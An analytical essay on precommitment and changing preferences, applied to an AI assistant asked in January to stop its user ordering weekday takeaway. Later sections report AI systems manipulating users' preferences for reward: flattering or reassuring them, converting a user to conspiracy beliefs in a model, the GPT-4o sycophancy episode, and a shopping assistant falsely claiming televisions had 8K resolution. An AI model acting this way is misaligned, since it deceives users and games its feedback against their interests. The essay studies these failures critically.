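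American law mostly avoids the problem by refusing to enforce promises that people make to themselves. Schelling notes that he can't check into a weight-loss resort and legally bind the staff to keep him there when he asks to leave. He sees this as a gap in the law because he thinks freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself. Sugden thought that freedom had no value to the continuing person. But Schelling also sees dangers in enforcing such promises. The wrong self may act first and protect its own bad habits. An emergency may come up, or circumstances may change, as when someone who has sworn off smoking learns that they are dying anyway. And if people can make binding promises to themselves, employers, judges or spouses may demand that they do so.

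### A promise to a younger man

Derek Parfit (1984) gives the best-known argument that an earlier self can bind a later one in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in a few years. The man is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. Then he asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

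In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit accepts that people of sound mind can normally release others from promises made to them. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. OpenAI's rule that later instructions supersede earlier ones works the same way. The wife can consider herself still bound only if she thinks she made the promise to somebody else, the young man she married, who no longer exists and so can't release her.

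This depends on Parfit's view of personal identity. He thinks a person's survival consists in physical and psychological continuity, and that psychological connections such as memories, intentions and character can weaken over a lifetime. When they have weakened greatly, it can be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) replies that the example is more complicated than Parfit thinks, and that his view may be much harder to live by than he allows.

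Parfit's argument would apply to the takeaway user only if their rule about weekday dinners were so central to who they are that dropping it would make them a different person. Hardly anybody feels that way about takeaway. The argument is also risky for an assistant to use, because it would let the assistant treat any user who had changed their mind as an impostor.

Parfit also discusses a smaller case, in which a friend makes you promise never to give them cigarettes, then begs you for one. You may think they can't release you from the promise, because addiction clouds their judgment. This case is closer to the takeaway order. Keeping the promise doesn't require a theory of successive selves, and your friend is still free to walk to a shop. An assistant that refuses to order noodles is in much the same position, provided the user can still order through the restaurant's own app.

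### Giving each self a vote

Richard Pettigrew notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that we tend to side with the earlier preference when the later one is brief and tied to a situation, such as sitting at a poker table. We are much less inclined to do so when the change lasts, as when someone who never wanted children adopts a child and comes to love family life.

Some theorists say that a rational person should choose the plan that best satisfies their current preferences and then follow it exactly. Pettigrew objects that a person who adopted a plan for their whole life could then never act on a new preference. He sees no reason why past preferences should control later choices so strictly.

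Pettigrew prefers to treat a person as a group of selves who exist at different times. He set out this view in a 2019 book, and in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post about it, he describes himself as "a corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. Each self should decide by a weighted average of what all of them want. Suppose the January user and the Wednesday-morning user each rate skipping takeaway 3 points above ordering it, and the 10 pm user rates ordering 7 points higher. If w is the weight of the 10 pm user, the average favors ordering when

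7w > 3(1 - w)

The method favors the noodles if the 10 pm user has more than 30% of the weight. Pettigrew leaves open how much weight each self should get, and Schelling would doubt that the three selves' points measure the same thing. But the method explains why a passing wish should usually count for less than a lasting one, since fewer selves share it.

Pettigrew also raises a problem for anyone who wants to respect autonomy. If autonomy belongs to each self, a precommitment reduces the later self's autonomy by taking away options, but if it belongs to the whole person, the same precommitment may be an exercise of autonomy. He doesn't claim to have solved this problem.

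### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

Doctors face the most serious form of this problem when a patient has dementia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and signs a document asking doctors not to prolong her life if she develops dementia. By the time she needs treatment to stay alive, she has dementia, no longer cares about her intellect, and enjoys gardening and music.

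In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues that her right to autonomy requires doctors to follow the document. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values, not because they know best what is good for them. We let people smoke, for example, even when they agree that they would be better off quitting. He concludes that a person who has lost the general capacity to shape their life this way can't exercise autonomy now, so the decision they made while they still had that capacity stands. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy.

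He tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one:

| When he begs for the transfusion | What doctors should do |
|---|---|
| He is competent and finds that he wants to live | Give it |
| An accident has deranged him, and he will be appalled when he recovers | Withhold it |
| He is competent, but he will be appalled tomorrow | Give it |

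The last two cases differ only in whether the man is competent when he asks, so his future regret can't be the reason to withhold the transfusion. Dworkin admits that his view has "austere consequences", because under it a patient with severe dementia who pleads to live has no right of autonomy to have that plea granted. He accepts that doctors might have other good reasons to grant it.

The law professor Rebecca Dresser puts the patient's present interests ahead of earlier instructions. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she argues that people overestimate how much a disability will harm them, and that patients often adapt to lives they would once have rejected. Many will also have forgotten the values behind their instructions. She wants doctors and families to consider how each option would affect the patient now and to reject those that would cause pain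 or distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes an earlier argument of hers that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so it makes little sense to serve interests the patient no longer has.

Dworkin answers that some interests, which he calls critical interests, outlast our awareness of them. For example, a sailor may care about preserving a wooden boat, and we can preserve it for his sake after he dies. Dworkin contrasts critical interests with experiential interests, such as enjoying music. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between Dworkin's view and the one he is answering. She argues that many patients with moderate Alzheimer's disease still value things, such as their families, even if they can't work out how to act on those values. She holds that such patients' present interests should take priority.

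Neither Dworkin nor Dresser gives the January instruction authority over an ordinary change of mind. Dworkin's argument would do so only if hunger destroyed the user's general capacity to run their own life. It doesn't, and Dworkin says that giving in to temptation can still be an exercise of autonomy. The March user is like the competent man to whom Dworkin would give a transfusion even though the man will be appalled tomorrow.

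Dresser's doubts about prediction apply fairly well here, because a user in January may also misjudge what a late shift in March will feel like. Her argument from present interests applies less well, because the woman with dementia will never again be the person who signed the document, while a tempted user may well agree with the January rule again the next morning. If the assistant looks after that user's interests from now on, it has to consider the regret they would feel on Wednesday as well as their hunger on Tuesday, and that could favor holding back the order.

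### Directives for a psychiatric crisis

Some psychiatric patients sign self-binding directives, in which they agree while well to involuntary admission or treatment during a future crisis. The German study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign the directive, and that the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. The Netherlands has had legal provisions for these directives since 2008 and updated the provisions in 2020, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

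Self-binding directives are meant for people who have suffered because treatment came too late, for example during a manic episode. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, a British study, identifies the main worry as how doctors who step in early can be sure that the patient's capacity to decide is impaired. If they wait until the impairment is obvious, the directive may come too late to help, but if they act sooner, they may override someone who has simply changed their mind. There is little evidence on what patients think of the directives, so it is hard to say how many would regret signing one.

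*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* discusses cases closer to the takeaway order. In these, others would enforce the contract even though the patient is most likely legally competent when refusing, such as when someone with a drug addiction wants to give in to a craving. The paper opposes such contracts for borderline personality disorder, and Dworkin's reasoning suggests the same conclusion.

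### Banning oneself from gambling

Gambling offers more evidence, because many places let gamblers ban themselves from casinos, betting shops or websites. *Self-exclusion from gambling* describes a scheme in Victoria, Australia, in which gamblers choose a ban of 6, 12, 18 or 24 months. They can end it early only after six months, another interview and written proof of counseling. No figures exist on how many people use such bans there, though the number is probably small.

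People often break these bans. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review, cites a program covering several venues in which about a third of participants gambled at a venue they had banned themselves from. Fear of embarrassment was the main reason people gave for keeping to the ban. Online, a gambler can switch to another company. One interviewee in *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences* took a three-month break from one company and was soon betting with another.

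Yet people who ban themselves generally report that it helped. *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level* summarizes earlier reviews and finds mixed evidence on whether people gamble less, but agreement that they benefit in areas such as mood and family relationships. Users of Sweden's national register, interviewed for *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, wanted a stronger commitment, with clearer obstacles to returning once a ban ends. These reports probably overstate the benefits, since people who resent their bans may be less willing to give interviews, but they suggest that regret isn't the usual outcome.

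Gamblers disagree about how long a self-imposed ban should last. In *‘We are not the ones to blame’*, a German interview study, one gambler, Carl, first favored one year because people would find it easier to sign up. He later argued for an unlimited ban that could perhaps be reversed one day. Another, Rainer, said he might have banned himself for life, because he was always "very radical" in the phases when he wanted to stop. A user writing New Year's resolutions may be in a similar phase.

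### Do people want the commitments they accept?

Somebody who asks for a commitment doesn't necessarily understand it or need it. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) examines contracts that restrict or penalize people's later choices and offer no financial gain. Many of the 1,248 participants in its gym attendance experiment accepted contracts to go more often, and as a result they exercised significantly more.

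Carrera and colleagues found that about half of the people who accepted a contract to go to the gym more often also accepted one to go less often. It is hard to see why someone who needs help getting to the gym would also want a penalty for going. They also found little connection between accepting a contract and either having self-control problems or knowing about them. When they gave people information about these problems, demand for the contracts fell. If people had accepted contracts because they understood their own weaknesses, the information should have raised demand or left it unchanged.

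By their estimate, offering the contracts made people worse off on balance. A fixed payment for each visit would have produced the same average increase in exercise more efficiently. These conclusions depend on an economic model and apply to gym contracts, while the smartphone users who limited their own screen time seem to have had a use for the limits. Still, the result gives designers a reason not to treat every "yes" on a set-up screen as a considered request.

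People can also choose the wrong commitment. *When Commitment Fails* describes an experiment in which low-income customers could open a savings account with a plan and a penalty they chose themselves. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of the customers defaulted and lost money. The penalties they chose may have been too small to keep them saving.

### When to honor the earlier instruction

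The arguments and evidence suggest that, to have authority over a later request, an earlier instruction should be explicit, informed and narrow, and should come with an agreed way to revoke it.

The person must have given the instruction explicitly, with the later situation in mind. Dworkin requires this even for dementia, and he doesn't accept guesses about what would fit the patient's character. An assistant therefore can't infer a precommitment from a year of healthy dinners. An instruction such as "Don't let me order takeaway on weekdays" easily meets this condition.

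It is less clear that the user was informed. They knew their own habits, but they may have been in a New Year's mood and may not have thought about late shifts. Besides asking about exceptions when the user made the rule, the assistant could have asked them to confirm it a week later. Similarly, Schelling suggests that people could be required to ratify contracts more than once if they tended to make them in haste.

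The January rule is broad. It covers every weekday and has no end date. A broad rule is more likely to apply to an evening the user didn't foresee, and the longer it lasts, the more likely the user is to have changed their mind. The case for holding the user to the rule would be much stronger if it expired at the end of March and excluded late shifts.

The rule also has no way out. A good way out is slow enough to outlast a craving but easy enough for somebody who has really changed their mind. Schelling (1984), in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, recommends rules that require notice before a relapse and let the person withdraw the notice. The takeaway user could cancel the rule at 10 pm, but the change would only take effect at breakfast, and they could withdraw the cancellation overnight. No company that profits from the order should control this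 process.

### Reminder, delay or refusal

The January rule fully meets one of the four conditions, so it deserves some weight but should not be decisive. The assistant can give it weight by reminding the user of the rule, holding the order for twenty minutes, or refusing to place it.

Let t be the probability that the user is giving in to temptation, s the share of tempted users whom an obstacle stops, and L the loss from a regretted order. Let k be the cost of the obstacle to a user who isn't tempted. The expected benefit is then

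t × s × L - (1 - t) × k

Suppose again that a regretted order costs $16. A reminder might stop 10% of tempted users and cost the others $0.50 in annoyance, while a delay might stop 40% and cost the others $3. Suppose refusal stops 70%, close to the share of gamblers who kept to the ban on several venues, and costs the others $16 because they lose their dinner. The expected benefits are:

| Chance of temptation | Reminder | Delay | Refusal |
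|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | -$0.08 | -$1.12 | -$10.56 |
| 30% | $0.13 | -$0.18 | -$7.84 |
| 50% | $0.55 | $1.70 | -$2.40 |
| 80% | $1.18 | $4.52 | $5.76 |

With these guesses, the assistant should place the order if the chance of temptation is below about 24%. A reminder is best up to about 34%, a delay up to about 73%, and refusal above that. The width of the middle range matters more than the exact figures. An assistant with one sentence from January and one from March can seldom be 73% sure of the user's motives, but "don't let me" makes temptation a serious possibility. A delay is therefore usually the better choice for the takeaway order.

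A delay also provides evidence about whether the rule is still useful. If the user cancels during the twenty minutes, it probably is. If they wait it out every time, the delay is just a nuisance, like a penalty that costs savers money without keeping them saving, and the assistant should suggest dropping it. But the user will still be hungry after twenty minutes, so they may wait and still regret the order.

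The calculation leaves out the user's interest in deciding for themselves, which is the strongest reason not to refuse. The assistant should refuse only if the user specifically asked it to and has a way to cancel that instruction. A recovering gambler might tell an assistant to block all casino deposits for six months, confirm the instruction a week later, and agree that any cancellation takes 72 hours. If that gambler then asks to deposit $2,000 at 2 am, the assistant should refuse and offer to start the 72-hour cancellation period.

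## Preferences that the system itself has changed

A 72-hour cancellation period protects a gambler from a passing craving, but not from a system that has spent months making gambling more attractive to them. The takeaway assistant could change its user's preferences in a similar way. Suppose it learned in January that the user rated it higher after conversations in which it played down their health worries, and by March the user sincerely no longer minds ordering in. If the developers count the user's satisfaction as success, they are rewarding the assistant for talking the user out of the rule.

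*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from almost the same case. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries produces more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

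### A decision process in which the person can change

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a system that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well. Their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, is

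M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the outside world, and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in, which include their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. An action can therefore change how the person will score later actions.

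Two reward functions can score the same action differently, so the designer has to decide which one counts. Treating θ as part of the state doesn't avoid this decision.

In one example, a system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it leaves him alone, he goes back to his natural state. Each version of Bob has a view about what the system should do, whichever state he is in at the time:

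| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | 10 | -100 |
| Influenced Bob's score | -100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. The totals depend on whose scores count:

| Whose scores count | Always leave alone | Always show theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 30 | -300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | -100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
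| Bob at the end | 30 | 300 |

The system should leave Bob alone under the initial reward function but convert him under the current one, because he objects only once and approves from then on. The case for conversion is even stronger under the final reward function, because the converted Bob also approves of the first step.

The total of 100 may not show that conversion is better for Bob, because it adds scores from two versions of him as if they used the same scale, which Schelling would doubt. Natural Bob could also protest that he would have said -1,000 if he had known how the system would use his answer. Influenced Bob could then raise his own score, and so on without end.

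Always using the initial reward function isn't safe either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to recover. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also adapt an example from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would then score each step at -10.

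In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would favor Bob's natural preferences but Diana's energized ones. Yet Carroll and colleagues gave the two examples the same numbers, so no formula that uses only those numbers can produce both judgments.

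### Eight ways to decide whose reward counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it would mean for a system to serve somebody whose reward function can change:

| Notion | What the system maximizes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The scores of the person as they are at each step | It converts Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Final reward | The scores of the person at the end | It converts Bob even if it acts only once |
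| Initial reward | The scores of the person at the start | It locks in an influenced Bob and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The scores of the person as they would have been without the system | It still pushes Derek into poetry, and can't help anyone develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only plans that leave the person's natural development unchanged | It rules out welcome influence, and often allows only inaction |
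| Myopic reward | The current person's score for the next step | It can still influence people, for example with clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | The scores of one reward function that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and the system may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | The best outcomes for every version of the person, using only plans that no version rates below inaction | It leaves Diana on the couch |

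The last notion is the most cautious attempt to allow some influence. Its first requirement is that for every cognitive state θ the person could reach, the expected total score of a plan π satisfies

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing)

The system must choose a plan that passes and that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This guarantees that no version does worse than if the system did nothing. But natural Bob and tired Diana both veto any action, so in their cases the system can only do nothing.

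Existing systems resemble some of these notions. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommenders that maximize clicks over time. They compare final reward to RLHF for chatbots, because annotators judge an answer after it has had its effect on them. They place Evans and colleagues' method of inferring the values behind people's biases under privileged reward. All these comparisons involve simplifications.

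Making systems plan less far ahead avoids the problem for Bob under real-time reward, because over two steps converting him scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. But it makes clickbait more likely, since clickbait scores well at once and disappoints people later. Carroll and colleagues also consider a simple class of cases in which only one change is possible and it is permanent. They prove that a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough period will always make the change if the changed person would give clearly higher scores on average than the unchanged person ever could.

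These examples show that each notion can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in practice. The model also assumes that the designer knows every reward function, how each action changes them, and what the person would have become without the system. A company could estimate what its users as a group would have preferred without its recommendations by switching them off for a random sample and comparing that sample's preferences with everyone else's. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

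### Can meta-preferences separate good influence from bad?

Bob's and Diana's cases differ in the users' meta-preferences (their preferences about what to prefer), which the numbers don't measure. Ashton and Franklin argue that only meta-preferences can separate welcome influence from manipulation. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that gradually taught him to like them would help him. They criticize an earlier proposal that penalizes a recommender for moving users away from the preferences they would develop under random recommendations. That penalty would also discourage the recommender from teaching him to like mushrooms.

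People also have preferences about how their preferences change. According to Ashton and Franklin, people generally welcome changes that come from seeking out knowledge or experience. Manipulation, however, happens without their permission, and it can still be manipulation if they know how it works. They suggest that a recommender that could predict the effect of an item should ask for consent first, as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them say that they don't really like them.

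This helps only if meta-preferences stay stable while ordinary preferences change. Ashton and Franklin, citing Pettigrew, assert that meta-preferences are more stable, with exceptions such as a chronic illness that changes what somebody cares about, but they offer no data of their own. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants gave up their choices more readily than their rules, which gives the claim some support, though only over a single session. But the Amsterdam snack experiment suggests that aspirations also change with appetite.

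Even if meta-preferences are stable over time, a system may still be able to change them. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change the user's preferences with their apparent approval. They don't know how easy this would be. In Carroll and colleagues' example, influenced Bob wants the system to keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he stops believing them. His view of how the system should treat him has changed along with his beliefs, so asking for his consent at that point would not protect him.

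A meta-preference is therefore better evidence if the system records it before the influence begins. But giving that record permanent authority would bring back lock-in. Preferences about the method of change partly avoid this, because they don't fix what the user ends up preferring. The takeaway user could say in January, "You can tell me if my situation changes, but don't try to talk me round." They would still be free to drop the rule for their own reasons.

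### Approval now, regret later

Some evidence from real assistants suggests that people can approve of things in the moment that they or others don't endorse later. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

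The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users' reaction. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

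OpenAI gives no measurements, and it made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. It also doesn't report whether the users who liked the model in the trial later regretted anything. The episode shows a company overruling its users' momentary approval, but it may not show users changing their minds.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's assistant Claude, comes closer to measuring regret. It used a language model to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary of the study reports about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases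 of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Sharma and colleagues then applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up with the average for all rated conversations:

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
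|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

In the cases involving actions, users typically sent a partner, a relative or someone they were dating a message that Claude had written. Some came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The users had usually asked for the message, so Claude hadn't imposed anything on them.

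The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Sharma and colleagues often identified the distorted actions and value judgments by the user's expressions of regret, so the low ratings for those conversations partly reflect how they were identified. The ratings before and after acting also come from different conversations, not from the same people at two points in time. Users who regretted something but never returned to that conversation aren't counted as regretful. People who rate conversations may not be typical users.

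The result for beliefs is the most worrying. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as that somebody was watching them, kept rating their conversations favorably. Like influenced Bob, they judged the system by beliefs it had helped give them. A person's later judgment is a useful check only if the system hasn't also changed what they base it on.

Developers may be able to keep these ratings from shaping a model. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial conversations, designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. When they used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the share of disempowering ones changed little, so the reward model didn't reproduce the users' apparent enthusiasm for them or counteract it.

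### Asking for feedback after the outcome

If people judge advice better once they know how it turned out, developers could wait before asking for their opinion. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose a cheaper version, in which another model simulates what happens after the conversation and an evaluator rates the advice with that outcome in view. The two kinds of feedback estimate:

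immediate value = expected U(outcome; θ), given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected U(outcome; θ), given a separate model of the world

U measures how good the outcome is for someone with preferences θ. An assistant can raise the immediate value by making the user too optimistic. This doesn't raise the hindsight value, because the separate model doesn't use the assistant's claims.

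Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shopping assistants, using a larger language model in place of human evaluators. They then tested two versions on 200 people, whose task was to buy a product that met a given requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated it. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and Liang and colleagues used this choice to measure regret.

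The utility score was -1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest available price divided by the price paid, so somebody who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
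| Average utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two assistants about equally at first, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the second. Participants who used the first would have done better on average by buying nothing. In one example from the simulations, an assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

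This is good evidence that hindsight can correct for false expectations, at least when the outcome is easy to check. It doesn't address changed preferences, because θ is the same in both formulas. The experimenters told participants what they needed, and no assistant could talk them out of wanting 8K. If a system does change what somebody wants, the changed person gives the hindsight feedback, so influenced Bob would give the system the highest rating. This makes hindsight feedback much like Carroll and colleagues' final reward.

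Developers could reduce this problem by recording what users want before they receive advice, then judging the outcome against both those earlier preferences and the users' later opinion. If only the later opinion is favorable, the users may have learned something, or the system may have changed what they want. Such cases would be worth examining before developers train on them.

### The four positions when the system has had a hand in it

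Suppose the takeaway assistant has spent two months playing down the user's health worries, and the user now wants noodles and has dropped the January rule. Defenders of following the latest preference can say that people often pick up tastes from friends, advertisements and shop displays, and that the user's wish still counts. An assistant that persuaded the user to want noodles and then refused to order them would wrong the user twice. This is a good reason to place the order, but not to reward the assistant for it in training. The company can respect the request and still leave it out of the data it uses to measure success. If the company counts such orders as successes, following the latest preference turns into real-time reward, with the same incentive to convert Bob.

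Asking the user what they want is less reliable once the assistant has influenced them. The assistant should at least mention its own part: "You asked me in January to stop you ordering takeaway. Since then I've told you several times not to worry about it." Few companies would be eager to write that message, and the assistant may not know how much difference its remarks made. It would have been better to ask in January whether the user wanted this kind of reassurance.

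Inferring a steadier preference also becomes harder, because the system has partly shaped the later choices. Ashton and Franklin point out that a recommender's predictions can improve because it has learned about its users, because the users have changed, or because it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. A system could rely on choices made before the influence, or on those of similar users who were never exposed to it. But it may then treat real growth as damage and steer the user back to their January preferences, as in the lock-in example.

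If the user never had a settled preference, the assistant can't have distorted one. That makes Sharma and colleagues' category of value judgments that aren't a person's own hard to apply, though it doesn't affect whether the user's beliefs are false. On this view every assistant shapes its users' preferences to some extent, so people have to agree on which methods are acceptable. A standard of the kind Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose could forbid an assistant from arguing against a rule the user has asked it to enforce, unless the user raises the subject. An auditor could check the January and February conversations for such arguments without deciding what the user really wanted.
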